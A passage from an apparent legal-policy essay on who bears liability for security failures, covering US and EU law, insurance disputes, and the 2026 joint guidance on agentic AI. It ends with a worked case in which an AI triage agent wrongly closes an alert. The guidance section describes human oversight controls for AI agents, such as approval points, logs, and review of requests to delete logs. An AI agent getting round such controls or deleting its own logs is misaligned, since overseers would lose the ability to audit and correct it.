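The United States has no equivalent federal law that makes software vendors strictly liable, so liability there depends mostly on contracts and state law. The organisation that lost the data is usually the easiest to sue. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nevada Casino Must Defend Most of Suit Over Ransomware Attack* (2025), Judge Navarro let about 55,000 current and former employees and customers of the Riverside casino pursue a negligence claim through a proposed class action. She held that the threat of identity theft was a sufficient injury for them to sue, even without proof of misuse. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company whose weak security is unfair to consumers.

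Directors are better protected in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, than under NIS2, because shareholders who blame the board for poor oversight must show bad faith. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed such a suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds, although intruders had used its product to reach many customers. CrowdStrike's directors and officers face similar suits, which the courts put on hold in 2025 until the shareholder case ends. Concealing a breach carries more legal risk than missing one. In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data theft.

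Cyber insurance can pay without anyone proving fault, but policies commonly set a deductible, lower limits for particular losses such as fraudulent payments, and a waiting period of several hours before they cover lost business. Some cover an outage only if an attack caused it, so they would exclude one caused by a faulty update unless the customer had bought cover for system failure. Affinity Gaming used $1.2 million of a $5 million policy on its breach, according to GGB News' *Affinity Sues Trustwave Over Cyberattack*.

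Insurers also dispute claims. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have already compensated the airline in full. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A company takes a similar risk if it tells its insurer that people review every alert but its staff approve closures in bulk. An insurer that pays can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, but the liability cap in the customer's contract also applies to the insurer.

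### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly on 1 May with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Under the guidance, policies should define legal accountability and who owns the risk, and people, not the agent, must decide in advance which actions need human approval.

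The guidance describes a new form of the problem of many hands. When several agents plan, search and act in turn, incomplete logs can make it hard to find which component or design choice caused an error. The guidance recommends keeping thorough records of what each agent did, giving each agent a separate identity, and having a person review any agent's request to delete logs.

In a summary republished by New Business, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that humans remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it has, the safeguards around it and the consequences. It wants a named owner and someone with the power and the incentive to stop the agent. This is close to Johnson's reply to Matthias, and it partly answers Elish, because an analyst who can't realistically intervene doesn't have that power.

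Taken literally, the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would rule out letting them close security alerts unsupervised, since a wrong closure can hide an intrusion. But SOCs want agents because there are so many alerts. The joint guidance says that agents can outpace the people who monitor them, but it gives no error rate at which unsupervised triage would become acceptable. In July the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) again recommended approval points for higher-risk activities and said people should be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary. A closed alert can be reopened, but this may happen only after money has been stolen.

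None of this is law, and the joint guidance says it is not legal advice. It could still affect a lawsuit, because a claimant can cite official advice as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to expect stricter compliance demands and to keep records of how they reduced the risks. The official advice is still changing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice issued on 20 August after several incidents with AI models.

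### One closed alert, party by party

Suppose in February 2027 a thief logs in at 2:40 with the password of a payroll clerk at a Belgian food wholesaler with 400 employees. A detector raises an alert. The company's managed security provider uses an AI triage agent, which searches for related activity on the payroll server and finds nothing, because the company stopped forwarding that server's logs in December. The agent closes the alert, and an analyst at the provider approves the closure along with 300 others. The thief copies the employees' bank details and replaces some of them with his own, so that €300,000 in salaries goes to him. Investigation and repairs cost another €100,000.

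The thief bears the most blame and is liable for everything, but nobody can find him.

The company still owes its employees their salaries, since paying a thief doesn't discharge the debt. It is also responsible for their data. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. The missing logs make this difficult for the company. The court also held that people can be compensated for a well-founded fear that their data will be misused. Paying each employee €100 would add €40,000 to the company's costs. Under NIS2, the company might also have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the intrusion, and a regulator could fine it for poor security.

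The company can sue the provider for breach of contract if the provider promised competent triage. The provider will answer that the company cut off the logs, and the company will reply that a competent provider would have noticed they had stopped. If the contract caps damages at €90,000, this argument may not change how much the company recovers. Even if a court put half the blame on the company, the provider's half of the €400,000 loss would still exceed the cap.

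The agent's vendor may deserve much of the moral blame. Tsegai and colleagues showed in 2026 that agents often treat an empty search as a sign of safety, so by 2027 a careful vendor should have tested for this. The company probably has no legal claim against the vendor, because its contract is with the provider. The provider can sue the vendor under their contract, up to any cap it contains. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help the company, and it doesn't cover the employees' exposed data or delayed wages either. An employee who suffered a medically recognised psychological injury might have a claim if the agent reached the market late enough for the new rules to apply.

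The supplier of the language model is even further removed from the failure, because it made a general model and the vendor decided what a search with no results should mean. If the supplier had changed the model in January without warning, and the old version would have escalated the alert, it would bear more of the moral responsibility. Its contract with the vendor would probably still limit what it owed.

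Insurance may pay more than any of the companies. A policy with a €50,000 deductible and a €150,000 limit for fraudulent payments would pay €200,000 if it covered the investigation in full. Even if the wholesaler also recovered the full €90,000 from the provider, it would be left with €110,000 of the original loss, and the insurer might claim part of the provider's payment.

The directors' legal position depends on what they knew and what they asked. One missed alert is poor evidence that they neglected their duties under NIS2. The evidence would be stronger if they had approved the service without asking how often the agent closed real alerts, or had done nothing after being told about the missing logs.

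The analyst is unlikely to pay anything. Belgian law generally protects employees from liability for ordinary mistakes at work, and the provider is liable for its staff's mistakes. But she approved the closure, so an incident report could easily list human error as the cause, and the provider could dismiss her. A fair investigation would first establish how long she had for each of the 300 approvals and whether her screen showed that the agent's search had returned no records.
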